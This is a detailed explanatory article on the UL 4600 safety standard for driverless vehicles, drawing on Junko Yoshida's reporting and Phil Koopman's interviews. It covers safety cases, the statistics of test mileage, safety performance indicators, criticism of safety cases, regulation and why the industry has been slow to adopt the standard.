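# Junko Yoshida's reporting on UL 4600 and interviews with Phil Koopman

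## Yoshida, Koopman and the drafting of a driverless-car standard, to 2019

UL 4600 is a voluntary American safety standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a safety organization in Northbrook, Illinois, that dates from 1894 and is known for its product certifications, first published it on April 1, 2020. A developer who follows the standard writes a safety case, a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. An independent assessor then checks that argument. The standard does not include a list of approved parts or a driving test.

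A company that satisfies its UL 4600 assessor earns no special certificate and does not have to announce the result. "The only people that know about it are the people in the room," Phil Koopman, the standard's lead technical contributor, said in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. Outsiders who want to know what the standard demands, and who is taking it seriously, therefore rely on the few reporters who follow standards committees. Most of these reporters, including Junko Yoshida, work for the trade press.

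Yoshida spent 11 years at a Japanese consumer electronics company before she turned to journalism. She began writing for EE Times, a publication for electronics engineers, in 1990, according to InformationWeek's *Junko Yoshida*. Over three decades there she rose from Tokyo correspondent to editor-in-chief and ran the West Coast and European bureaus, according to her Embedded Vision Summit biography. She was covering self-driving cars by July 2016, when she profiled the Hungarian software start-up AdasWorks and the chipmaker Nvidia. She quoted, among others, Kurt Shuler, then vice president of marketing at the chip-technology supplier Arteris, who described the article in *Arteris in EE Times Autonomous Driving Article by Junko Yoshida* (2016) and also appears in her 2019 reporting. In 2021 she and Bolaji Ojo started The Ojo-Yoshida Report, with Yoshida as editor-in-chief. She left after about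 three years and now publishes Junko's Tech Probe on Substack.

Koopman is an engineer and faculty emeritus at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. *Philip Koopman*, a profile from the Boston broadcaster WGBH, credits him with almost 30 years of work on autonomous-vehicle safety and with originating UL 4600. While UL was developing the standard, he was also chief technology officer of Edge Case Research, UL's partner on the project. He has since written a guidebook to the standard. In *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, Koopman says he has no formal relationship with UL beyond a voting seat on the panel responsible for the text. Even so, he is an advocate for a document he largely shaped, and his interviews need to be read with that in mind.

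### What the older standards left out

Carmakers already had an international standard for the safety of a car's electronics, ISO 26262. Its first edition came out in November 2011 and its second in December 2018, according to the Japanese publisher FOURIN (2020). The standard covers functional safety. The Japan Automobile Research Institute's *Functional Safety (ISO26262)* quotes the definition as the absence of unacceptable risk from hazards "caused by malfunctional behavior of electrical and/or electronic systems."

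ISO 26262 covers malfunctions. If a memory chip in a car's camera unit fails and the picture freezes as the car approaches a pedestrian at dusk, the manufacturer has to have provided some mechanism that catches the failure and keeps the car safe. The standard doesn't cover a case in which the camera works and the software has no bug in the ordinary sense, but a light haze blurs the pedestrian's outline and the car fails to detect the pedestrian. That case falls under a companion standard, ISO 21448, which deals with the "safety of the intended functionality," or SOTIF, as engineers call it. ISO issued it in January 2019 in a preliminary form, as a publicly available specification, which is why documents of the period call it ISO/PAS 21448.

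In both versions of the story, an attentive driver can see the pedestrian and brake. Without a driver, the car has to detect that it cannot see properly and respond sensibly, such as by slowing down or stopping out of traffic. It also has to handle the small problems that drivers deal with every day and that nobody wrote down as requirements. The survey *Validation Frameworks for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2020) identifies this as the limitation of both ISO standards, which were written for human-supervised vehicles. UL 4600 covers levels 4 and 5 on the industry's scale of driving automation, where no human supervises the driving.

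Human drivers were never a very reliable backup. *Transportation Safety of Highly Automated Vehicles from Design to Deployment* (2021), from the American research organization MITRE, cites research in which people made poor safety drivers. They need time to understand a situation before they can take over, and they usually have no formal training on the system. The paper concludes that a car relying on human fallback might be more dangerous than a fully automated one. Removing the driver is therefore not purely a loss, though it leaves the developer with nobody to hand a problem to or blame for it.

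Yoshida wrote about the two ISO standards on March 5, 2019, a few weeks before she turned to UL 4600. In *AV Safety Ventures Beyond ISO 26262*, Yoshida (2019) explained that a car could comply with ISO 26262, run bug-free software and still fail on the road. Riccardo Mariani, Intel's chief functional safety technologist, told her, "We don't think ISO 26262 is enough," and brought up the fatal Uber collision in Arizona the year before.

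Shuler told Yoshida that the committee had decided by a "close vote" to make SOTIF a separate standard, with skeptics doubting the need for one. By his account, the delegates had little in common. Some had pioneered electronic control units for cars, some came from newcomers such as Tesla and Waymo, and in between were traditional carmakers and their big suppliers, which were used to a slower and more regulated business. Shuler thought SOTIF was useful as "a way to think about safety" and necessary, but not sufficient.

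Both men worked for suppliers to the car industry, which have their own reasons to welcome more safety engineering. That might influence Shuler's opinion of SOTIF, but it is less likely to explain his story of the vote, which shows that even car-safety professionals disagreed about whether fault-free failures needed their own standard.

### Why test miles cannot settle it

Driverless cars would have to travel impractically far for anyone to judge their safety by counting deaths, which is the obvious alternative to writing standards of this kind.

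Suppose a developer wants to show, with 95% confidence, that its cars cause fewer than one death per 100 million miles. If deaths occur at random, at a constant average rate of one per M miles, the chance of driving T miles without a death is e^(−T/M). The developer has to choose T so that cars with a death rate exactly at the limit would have no more than a 5% chance of driving that far without a death. Setting e^(−T/M) equal to 0.05 gives T = M × ln 20, or about 3M. With M at 100 million miles, the fleet has to drive about 300 million miles without a death.

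In a series of blog posts in March 2019, Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation*, and its companion pieces, worked the same sum from American road deaths in 2016. The rate that year was 1.18 per 100 million miles, or one death per 85 million miles. They also allowed for deaths during the test. With r deaths the required distance becomes

T = M × χ²(0.95, 2r + 2) / 2

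where χ²(0.95, 2r + 2) is the 95th percentile of a chi-square distribution with 2r + 2 degrees of freedom. A death does not fail the car outright, but it makes the test a good deal longer:

| Deaths during the test | Multiple of M | Miles needed, limit of 1 death per 100 million | Miles needed, limit of 1 death per 85 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 300 million | 255 million |
| 1 | 4.74 | 474 million | 403 million |
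| 2 | 6.30 | 630 million | 535 million |

A hundred test cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would cover about 22 million miles a year, so they would need nearly 14 years to reach 300 million. Even a car ten times safer than the limit would have roughly a one-in-four chance of a death within those 300 million miles, and the developer would then have to extend the test to 474 million.

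This calculation assumes that the car does not change during the test. In practice, developers test to find problems and fix them, which aerospace engineers call "fly-fix-fly." Each fix can introduce a new fault. Koopman, Kane and Black point out that anyone relying on road miles alone to rule that out has to restart the mileage count after every change that could affect safety. If the hundred-car fleet above got new driving software every month, no version would accumulate even 2 million miles, less than 1% of what the calculation requires.

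The formula also requires failures to be independent, but in a fleet they often aren't. Every car runs the same software and so has the same defects. A blizzard affects all the cars in a city at once, and so does Halloween, when pedestrians in costume look like nothing in the training data. The three authors define an edge case as a rare situation that needs its own design work and that the designers have missed. If edge cases are practically endless, fixing them one by one as they turn up may barely improve safety.

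Simulation makes it easier to accumulate test miles, but someone still has to decide which events to simulate. A car that passes every scenario in a test suite is free of the bugs the suite can find, though it may still have others. Crash statistics from human drivers are an imperfect guide to which scenarios to include, because they leave out situations that people handle without thinking and a machine might not. Counting minor crashes instead of deaths would produce data much faster, but the developer would then have to show that the ratio of minor to fatal crashes is the same for its cars as for human drivers.

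Koopman had a standard to promote when he published these posts, but the core of the argument is much older than UL 4600. Computer scientists were writing in 1993 about the infeasibility of testing life-critical software to very high reliability, and Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the statistics to self-driving cars in 2016. Road testing can quickly show that a car is unsafe, since several deaths in the first few million miles would be damning, but it can't show in any reasonable time that a car is safe if its software keeps changing. Koopman and his co-authors accept that a developer could combine road data with rigorous engineering analysis, and a safety case is a way to set out that combined argument so that somebody else can check it.

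### The draft and its first coverage

UL 4600 grew out of a talk on the state of self-driving development that Mike Wagner, chief executive of Edge Case Research, gave at UL Ventures Day on April 26, 2018. A month earlier, an Uber prototype had struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, the first recorded traffic death involving an autonomous vehicle. After the event, Deborah Prince, a standards program manager at UL, began talking to Wagner about writing a standard. The standard does not prescribe technology, though Prince told Mobility Engineering she knew from the start that people would expect it to. For instance, developers don't have to use lidar, the laser ranging that many self-driving cars depend on.

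By March 28, 2019, UL had a draft and was recruiting an advisory panel to revise it, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Vehicle Technology* (2019). The notice also pointed to a feature in Wired, so Yoshida was not the first to cover the story. EE Times ran her "UL Takes Autonomy Standards Plunge" on April 16, 2019, almost a year before the standard came out. Later that year, Koopman, Wagner and two co-authors cited it in their paper on the approach behind the draft, where it was the only news article among the references.

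According to their paper, the drafters wanted the standard to specify what an overarching safety case has to cover. Both the standard and the safety case would change as the technology developed and people learned from using it. The drafters also considered an external assessment process necessary to keep lessons from being lost and to provide some transparency.

Shuler had complained to Yoshida in March that SOTIF gave engineers a way to think and not much more. UL 4600 has no pass mark either, but he viewed it more favorably. In December 2019, he wrote in Semiconductor Engineering's *Taking Self-Driving Safety Standards Beyond ISO 26262* that the UL approach was "at minimum very auditable" and an important step, because developers would have to support their claims with evidence and list the cases they had not tested.

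The published standard weakened the external assessment. It requires an independent assessor but allows that person to be an employee of the company, though Koopman encourages developers to hire an outside firm. Allowing an in-house assessor is a significant concession for anyone who hoped the process would bring transparency.

Meanwhile, UL had competition. Axios' *Companies look to define safety guidelines for self-driving cars* (2019) reported several rival announcements in one week of July 2019. Eleven companies, including BMW and Intel, published a 157-page report with 12 guiding principles, and Nvidia said it was leading a group of European suppliers working on assessment methods. Each group hoped the rest of the industry would follow it. Later that month, Uber's self-driving division published its own safety case framework for anyone to use. Nat Beuse, the division's head of safety,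 was among the first to join the UL panel, so the company whose prototype had killed the pedestrian in Tempe contributed to the standard.

UL released a review draft in October 2019 and held a webinar to explain it, and stakeholders submitted hundreds of comments. Mobility Engineering put the panel at 31 members, while Yoshida (2020), in *AV Come Together Right Now Over Safety*, put it at 32 voting members. Members included Uber, Argo AI, Aurora, Nissan, Intel, Liberty Mutual and the US Department of Transportation. Neither article names Waymo or Tesla as a member, but neither gives a complete list. The voting version, UL (2019), is dated December 13, 2019, and is nearly identical to the first edition. Koopman later uploaded it, with UL's permission, to the Internet Archive, where it is free to read.

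## How UL 4600 works, from its publication in 2020

The first edition of UL 4600 is 281 pages long and consists mostly of lists of hazards, practices and pitfalls. Koopman described them to Mobility Engineering as "all the 'Did you think of that?' things to consider." A developer uses the lists to write and check its safety case.

Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, traces the idea of a safety case to three British industrial accidents: the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. According to Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, UL took its definition of "safety case" from a British defense standard.

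A safety case starts with a claim, a statement that could turn out to be false. The developer divides it into narrower claims until test results, measurements or analyses can support each one directly. These are the evidence, and the argument explains why they are a good enough reason to believe the claim. Each claim also comes with the conditions under which it should hold. As Hawkins explains, most safety arguments are inductive, so good evidence makes a claim more probable without proving it mathematically, and a new fact can still overturn it.

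### A robotaxi and a pedestrian at night

Suppose a developer's top claim is that its robotaxi yields to pedestrians at night with acceptably low risk. (The figures in this example are invented.) The claim applies to streets with working lights and a 30 mph speed limit, in dry weather or rain but not in fog or snow. Engineers call such limits the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which an automated vehicle is designed to drive. The developer might divide the top claim into three narrower claims.

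| Subclaim | Why it matters | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects a pedestrian from at least 130 feet away | At 30 miles an hour the car needs about 80 feet to stop | 50,000 labeled night sightings, with the rates of missed pedestrians and false alarms |
| Once it has detected a pedestrian, the car stops in time | Detection is no use if the car misjudges where the person is going | Closed-course runs with moving dummies, simulated crossings, brake tests on wet roads |
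| The car notices when it can't see well enough, and slows down or stops somewhere safe | The other subclaims hold only in the stated conditions | Tests with dirty lenses, dead streetlights and artificial haze |

The 80 feet allows half a second to react and then firm braking on a wet road. The developer is mostly free to choose its evidence. But for claims about how well a car perceives its surroundings, the standard requires at least the rates of missed objects and of "ghost" objects that aren't there, according to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021).

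An assessor reviewing the 50,000 sightings might notice that none shows a road worker in a reflective vest. Koopman and Widen give a similar example, in which a system trained on too few people in yellow clothing fails to recognize a construction worker as a person. With no road workers in the evidence, nobody knows whether the robotaxi misses them. Hawkins calls this kind of challenge undercutting. Now suppose the developer records 200 workers in vests and the car misses 20. This is a rebuttal, meaning evidence that the claim is false. It would be easy to overlook in the totals. If the car missed 50 of the original 50,000 pedestrians, adding the workers raises its overall miss rate only from 0.10% to 0.14%, even though it misses one worker in ten.

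The developer can retrain the software and test it again, or it can narrow the operating conditions by keeping its cars away from roadworks at night. Narrowing the conditions creates a new claim to support, because a car with no driver has to recognize roadworks to avoid them.

Good test results can also be misleading. Koopman, Kane and Black point out that a car might avoid a pedestrian only because its route planner, which can involve some randomness, happened to pick a path around the person. The developer therefore has to show that the car passed for the right reason.

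### Prompts and assessors

Each clause of UL 4600 states a requirement and then lists prompts, which are items the safety case has to consider. The prompts include lightning striking a moving car and a black tire tread lying on a freshly paved black road. UL grades every prompt as mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended.

A developer can leave out a prompt that has no bearing on its vehicle. "You only have to do the stuff that matters," Koopman told Mobility Engineering. A company whose cars have no lidar, for instance, doesn't need to address lidar faults. A hunch that something will never happen is a much worse reason for leaving out a prompt. In an example from Koopman, Kane and Black, a developer may decide after analyzing the risk that the car doesn't have to keep driving after a lightning strike, but it can't dismiss the strike as "unrealistic" when there are data on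 lightning hitting vehicles.

UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) describes the standard's requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" and says design teams are expected to add items of their own to its prompts. It also extends the safety case beyond the car to anything that materially affects its safety, including infrastructure and support services.

The development team and an independent assessor both check the safety case. In the first edition, the team did the substantive technical review of its own case, and the assessor mainly audited whether the case was complete and traceable, according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*. Kurt Shuler's word for the draft, "auditable," fits that arrangement well. Koopman (2022) explains in *ANSI/UL 4600 Version 2* that under the second edition the team still vets its own case, but the independent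 assessor now examines the technical substance as well as the form. In the robotaxi example, an assessor who only audited the paperwork could confirm that the detection claim had evidence attached, but would have to examine the evidence itself to notice the missing road workers.

UL 4600 leaves the developer to decide how much risk is acceptable and how many miles to test. Underwriters Laboratories (2020) stated in its announcement that the standard sets no acceptable level of risk, requires no particular technology or driving test, and has no requirements for the ethics of releasing a product. UL (2023) explains that the developer has to argue that its mix of analysis, simulation, closed-course testing and road testing is good enough for the original vehicle and for each software update.

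UL 4600 defines a vehicle as safe if its remaining risk is acceptable as defined in the safety case, so the company that writes the safety case also proposes its own risk target. Two companies could choose quite different targets and both conform. An assessor can object to a lenient target, but UL 4600 provides no number to support the objection.

### Safety performance indicators

A safety case written before launch is partly a prediction. Koopman and Widen write that ISO 21448 presumes developers will reduce risk to a reasonable level before release, while UL 4600 allows for considerable uncertainty at launch and requires developers to keep measuring afterward.

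Developers check the claims in their safety case with safety performance indicators (SPIs). *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an SPI as a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement falls on the wrong side of the threshold, the claim is false and the developer has to fix the safety case. A 1% miss rate for one camera is not an SPI by itself, since nobody can tell whether 1% is good enough without knowing what the other sensors catch. How smoothly the car takes corners is usually not an SPI either, because it matters to passengers but might have nothing to do with crashes.

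Suppose, again with invented figures, that the robotaxi's safety case allows one failure to yield per 100 million miles, and that the fleet has driven 200 million. The developer should expect about two failures. If failures happen independently and at a constant average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 2, and the chance of six or more is

P(N ≥ 6) = 1 − e^(−2) × (1 + 2 + 2²/2! + 2³/3! + 2⁴/4! + 2⁵/5!) ≈ 0.017

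or about 1.7%. After six failures, then, either the developer has had the kind of bad luck that comes up once in 60 tries or the claim is wrong, and the claim needs a review. The choice of six is a compromise, however, as the right-hand column of this table makes clear.

| Failures in 200 million miles | Chance if the fleet is exactly at its limit | Chance if it fails twice as often as allowed |
|---|---|---|
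| 3 or more | 32% | 76% |
| 4 or more | 14% | 57% |
| 5 or more | 5.3% | 37% |
| 6 or more | 1.7% | 21% |

A fleet that failed twice as often as its safety case allowed would still stay below six failures about four times in five. A threshold of four would catch such a fleet more than half the time, but it would also raise a false alarm for one in seven fleets that failed exactly as often as allowed. A single bad software release could also cause several failures in a week, which would violate the assumption that failures are independent.

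Rare failures also take a long time to appear. The hundred-car test fleet from the mileage calculation would need about nine years to drive 200 million miles. Developers therefore also need indicators for far more common events earlier in the chain of events, such as one camera losing a pedestrian whom the other sensors still detect. Koopman and Kane include measures of the company's own work, like maintenance mistakes per thousand repairs. They also caution that a single incident in one car may fall within the budget, and that somebody has to check the whole fleet's history to find out.

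### The editions of 2020, 2022 and 2023

UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), the first edition, used light road vehicles as its worked example, though UL expected many of the prompts to suit other machines. The second edition followed on March 15, 2022. It changed the assessor's role and revised the sections on safety cases, hazards, sensors and object tracking. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022) also lists a new requirement that an occupant be able to get out safely on demand.

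UL had meanwhile convened a panel to write a separate standard for driverless trucks, UL 4600-2. Its members concluded that trucks and cars weren't different enough to need two documents, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Second Edition of UL 4600 Published*, and UL merged the panels. On March 17, 2023, the third edition added trucks to the main standard, defined safety performance indicators more precisely, and added requirements for how a vehicle behaves after an incident.

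A crash later in 2023 showed the need for rules about what happens after an incident. A robotaxi operated by Cruise, General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The robotaxi stopped, lost track of the pedestrian and then pulled over, dragging the person underneath.

UL originally expected to revise the standard about once a year, but the American National Standards Institute's web store still lists the 2023 edition as the most recent. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, published by the engineering society SAE in April 2026) combines UL 4600 with ISO 5083, a newer international standard for designing and validating automated driving systems. UL 4600 provides the structure of the safety case, and ISO 5083 adds design principles, risk criteria and validation metrics.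 This would supply some of what UL 4600 leaves unspecified, but the paper is a proposal for organizing the work and offers no evidence that cars developed this way crash less.

### Leveson's objection and the Nimrod

The best-known critic of safety cases is Nancy Leveson, an MIT aeronautics professor who took up the subject after advising the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. She examined safety cases as a basis for regulation in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) and restated her objections in a 2014 mailing-list thread, *The Next Accident Awaits*. Her first objection is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes and discount contrary evidence. An engineer whose job is to argue that a car is safe will find reasons that it is. Reviewers have the same bias, she wrote, so a second reader doesn't necessarily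 help. She also doubted that regulators could find people with the expertise to judge any kind of argument a company might make.

The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance plane illustrates her objection. On September 2, 2006, the plane caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel met a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case had taken four years to write and cost more than £400,000. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the document was full of errors and missed the key dangers. According to *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books, he blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

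Haddon-Cave (2017) wrote in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the manufacturers wrote the Nimrod's safety case, and hardly anyone at the plane's home base knew it existed. About 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, were still open or poorly controlled when officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session. He wanted the armed forces to rename such documents "risk cases" so that people would stop assuming the system was safe. But he wanted to keep them, calling safety cases "invaluable" when used properly, and his inquiry found that a competent one would have saved the aircraft.

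Habli, Alexander and Hawkins accept part of Leveson's criticism. They reject the premise that developers only write safety cases after finishing the design, but they find the risk of confirmation bias credible. They also concede that nobody has settled whether most safety activities, including safety cases, are effective and worth their cost. Leveson also complained about the lack of evidence, but her own comparison has problems. She pointed out that civil aviation, which has an excellent safety record, relies on prescriptive rules, yet in the same thread she called it "dicey at best" to link countries' accident rates to their style of regulation. Aviation also differs from other industries in many ways besides its rules. Prescriptive rules of the kind she favors draw on long experience of accidents, which driverless cars didn't have in 2020.

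UL 4600 has three defenses against confirmation bias. Its prompts make a team consider what other people think could go wrong. An independent assessor reviews the safety case and has less stake in the conclusion than the people who wrote it. After launch, safety performance indicators can show that the case was wrong. The indicators are probably the strongest defense because they don't depend on anyone's willingness to be persuaded, although the developer picks their thresholds.

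In the first edition, the assessor's main task was to audit for completeness, which might have caught the Nimrod's open risks. It would have been less useful against an argument that was complete but bad, and Haddon-Cave complained that auditors looked at process rather than substance. The 2022 edition is better in this respect. The prompts could do harm if a team treated them as a form to fill in, because this could produce the kind of long document he also objected to, which gives trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones.

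Hawkins suggests a further remedy that would fit within UL 4600. Each time the team writing the safety case divides a claim into subclaims, it would stop and look for reasons the claim might be false before going further. For the robotaxi, the team would ask which pedestrians the car might miss before collecting 50,000 sightings of the ones it probably sees.

### Koopman's wider definition of safety

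Koopman has since concluded that the usual definitions of safety, including the one in UL 4600, are too narrow. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (2025) found that United Nations and European Union rules on automated driving share ISO 26262's notion of safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and use human driving as the baseline. Companies often promise something simpler, a "positive risk balance," meaning their cars do less harm overall than human drivers.

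Koopman told Autonomous Vehicle International in 2025 that reducing total harm is only the starting point. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 100 people a year, 20 of them pedestrians, and the robotaxis that replace them kill 50, 40 of them pedestrians. Total deaths would halve, but pedestrian deaths would double. Koopman expects "tremendous pushback" against outcomes like this. He would have developers first meet separate limits on overall risk, risk shifted to vulnerable people, negligent driving and specific dangerous behaviors, along with ethical and legal requirements. Only then could they optimize for whatever they liked, including profit.

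His examples come from San Francisco, where the fire department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis getting in its way. Nobody showed definitively that any of these incidents had injured a person, but a car blocking a fire engine puts people elsewhere at risk. The robotaxi from the earlier example could fully satisfy its top claim by stopping for every pedestrian and still block a fire engine by staying in the middle of the street.

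Koopman and Widen had already drafted new definitions that UL 4600 could adopt. A safety case would have to show that the vehicle meets a comprehensive set of constraints, and it could no longer limit its claim to a given environment, because a driverless car has to cope when conditions change. They want the standard's text changed because companies that care mainly about compliance will interpret a loose definition in the least demanding way.

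The proposal makes the safety case harder to write, and someone must still decide how much of each kind of risk is acceptable. Koopman and Widen acknowledge that some constraints could reduce the overall benefit, possibly even overall safety. In one of their hypotheticals, a car that rolls through stop signs at empty intersections has fewer rear-end collisions and is safer on balance. They expect that people would still consider the car an unreasonable risk because the manufacturer programmed it to break the law.

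## Why companies have been slow to adopt UL 4600, 2020 to 2026

Developers have been able to use UL 4600 since April 2020, and Koopman is still trying to persuade them to do so. In The Driverless Digest's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety with Professor Phil Koopman* (June 2025), he and the host discussed how the industry was "responding (or not responding)" to the standards he advocates.

At The Ojo-Yoshida Report, Yoshida interviewed Koopman and other experts, including Bryan Reimer, a research scientist at MIT. "We cannot let the finances drive here," Reimer told her, according to MIT News. In 2026 she and Koopman started a joint newsletter and podcast, *Phil & Junko on AV Safety*. In the first episode, which they introduced in *Remote Operators and Their Accountability*, she asked him whether Senator Ed Markey had put the right questions to the companies in a Senate inquiry into the people who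 help robotaxis from a distance. Koopman answered that Markey had paid too little attention to who is accountable for what remote operators do.

Yoshida and Koopman closed the first season with a joint essay, *Five Rules of the Road for Automated Vehicle Success*. They argue that any other industry would have faced independent assessment and mandatory safety standards before it exposed the public to such an immature technology. Because Koopman co-wrote the essay, it isn't independent support for his views.

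### What American law requires

Autonomous vehicle developers largely decide for themselves when their cars are safe enough because there are no federal performance standards for these vehicles, according to Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026). American carmakers certify their own vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes standards for equipment such as brakes and airbags, and it can investigate defects and order recalls, but it doesn't approve models before they go on sale. A robotaxi built on an ordinary car can meet all of those standards without anyone in government examining how its software drives.

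States and cities fill some of the gap. California requires companies to report crashes during testing, and New York City requires them to follow SAE J3018, an industry standard for road tests with a safety driver on board. But a company can follow that standard without writing a safety case for a car with no driver.

In December 2020, NHTSA put forward a possible framework for regulating the safety of automated driving. Koopman later reminded members of Congress about it at a hearing, and told AutoVision News that the Department of Transportation only needed a mandate from Congress. He testified again on July 26, 2023, before a House subcommittee. In *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (Koopman, 2023), he also asked for rules on partly automated cars, which still need an attentive driver. He warned that poor driver monitoring and badly designed controls lead to injuries and deaths,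 and could put some American-made vehicles at a disadvantage abroad.

Other countries may require safety cases before the United States does. In 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving, with American support, according to *UN Approves AV Global Regulations*. Manufacturers will need an audited safety management system and a safety case, and their cars will have to drive at least as well as a competent human. Under the UN agreement on global vehicle rules, a country that votes for a rule has to consider it through its own rulemaking but can still decline to adopt it. US federal rulemaking in 2026 has dealt with narrower questions, such as brake-pedal requirements for cars without a driver.

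Safety cases are still voluntary in the United States, but a company that wants to run robotaxis in a country that adopts the UN rules will have to write one, whatever it thinks of UL 4600.

### The industry's objections

Koopman has collected many of the industry's objections himself, so the public often reads them in the words of an opponent, who may make a weaker case for the companies than they would. In 2021 he published an EE Times article about a "dirty dozen" of myths that companies use to keep regulation to a minimum. Critical Link's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), a summary on an electronics company's blog, reports that he sees potential benefits in the technology but considers it "immature."

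One complaint is that any standard is premature and would lock in today's technology. Koopman replies in *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* that the standard leaves the choice of technology to the developer. He also expected UL to update the text frequently, with a transition period in which companies could keep using the older version. Updates have been less frequent than he expected, and UL hasn't issued a new edition since 2023.

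The lock-in worry has some merit for companies that train a single neural network to turn camera images directly into steering and braking. A UL 4600 safety case addresses how often a car's perception system misses objects or detects ones that aren't there, and such a network may never produce a list of objects to check. The developer could still test whether the car brakes for pedestrians, but would have more trouble breaking the claim that it does into smaller claims. This makes the safety case harder to write, but a system that is hard to inspect needs a good argument for its safety more than most systems do.

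Companies also worry about trade secrets. Koopman answers that a developer doesn't have to show its safety case to the public or to any outside firm. The assessment report states how far the company has met the requirements and leaves out the case's contents. This answers the objection fairly well, but a company gets little public credit for writing a good safety case if nobody outside can read it.

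The nonprofit that publishes UL 4600 sells copies of it but charges nothing for conformance. Its for-profit sister company offers assessments, but developers can get them elsewhere. Koopman's reply about cost covers these fees, which are probably the smallest part of the total. Developers spend far more on the engineers who write the safety case, gather evidence for it and revise it after each software update, and he doesn't estimate that expense.

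Some developers would rather rely on the standards they already use. They can keep those standards, because UL 4600 is meant to be used on top of ISO 26262 or MIL-STD-882, the American military's system-safety standard, to check that the pieces add up to a safe vehicle. A company with strong in-house methods has a better argument for not adopting UL 4600, since it might already be doing most of what the standard calls for under other names. Koopman answers in *Independence and Safety* that good intentions aren't enough. Cost and schedule pressure, complacency and ignorance of why a rule exists all tempt people to cut corners, so both the design team and the manufacturer need independent oversight.

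Finally, supporters of fast deployment argue that delay leads to more deaths. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, RAND argued in 2017 that even a 10% improvement on human drivers could justify putting automated cars on the road early, provided that they kept improving and regulators adapted. That is a serious argument against waiting for perfection, but UL 4600 doesn't require perfection. Developers choose their own risk targets, so one could aim for a 10% improvement and still conform. Koopman disputes a cruder argument, that computers must be safer because human error supposedly causes 94% of crashes. If that figure were right and computers made no errors, they would have about 6% as many crashes as human drivers. He told AutoVision News that the figure comes from misreading a government study and that computers make driving mistakes too.

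By Koopman's account, companies or their supporters have given all of these reasons, but he suspects a simpler motive. In *Debunking AV Industry Positions on Standards and Regulations*, he writes that "as far as I can tell," companies want to avoid both regulation and their industry's own safety standards. He infers this from their public positions. Even companies that are sincere about safety would have reasons to hold back, because no regulator requires UL 4600, few passengers have heard of it, and a written record of known risks could be awkward in a lawsuit.

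### Safety cases without a conformance claim

Several leading developers have nevertheless adopted the safety case itself. Aurora, which bought Uber's self-driving division, published a safety case framework in 2021, two years after Uber published its own. Waymo also has one, which Francesca Favaro, its head of safety best practices, discussed on SAE International's *The Urgency of AV Safety* (2024).

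Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, released its framework in August 2026, the week it began charging passengers in Las Vegas. Its vehicle has no human controls, so a passenger can't take over if something goes wrong. Axios, which saw the framework first, reported that it describes how Zoox decided the vehicle was ready. Zoox (2026) writes that the safety case assesses how hardware, software and operations work together. The company is well placed to assess this because it builds the vehicle, writes the software and runs the fleet.

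A framework of this kind shows how a company organizes its argument. To judge the argument, a reader would need evidence, such as how often the car missed a pedestrian at night and how many nights it drove. Publishing the framework doesn't establish conformance to UL 4600 either. A company can truthfully say that UL 4600 informed its work if its engineers read the standard and used parts of it, but to conform, it has to meet the requirements for its particular vehicle, including the inconvenient prompts. Koopman's dirty dozen includes the claim that a company follows the "spirit" of a standard, which doesn't commit the company to anything others can check.

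The independent assessor may work for the company, so even a claim of full conformance doesn't show that an outsider did the assessment. A customer or regulator who wants an outside opinion has to ask who did the assessment, which edition they used and which software version they looked at. A company can also conform without telling anyone, so its silence doesn't show that it ignores the standard. Public documents show that safety cases have spread among robotaxi developers, but not how many of those cases would pass a UL 4600 assessment.

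### Waymo's crash record

Waymo can answer calls for standards more directly, by saying that its cars rarely hurt anyone. The company says they are more than ten times safer than the average human driver. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) cites Waymo's report of 94% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death, and 93% fewer that injure pedestrians, over 220 million miles without a human driver. If a company can achieve this with its own methods, UL 4600 might seem like unnecessary paperwork.

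Those figures come from Waymo, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers, has since produced its own figures, announcing on July 23, 2026 that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Waymo welcomed the result as confirmation of its own research, according to Streetsblog USA (2026).

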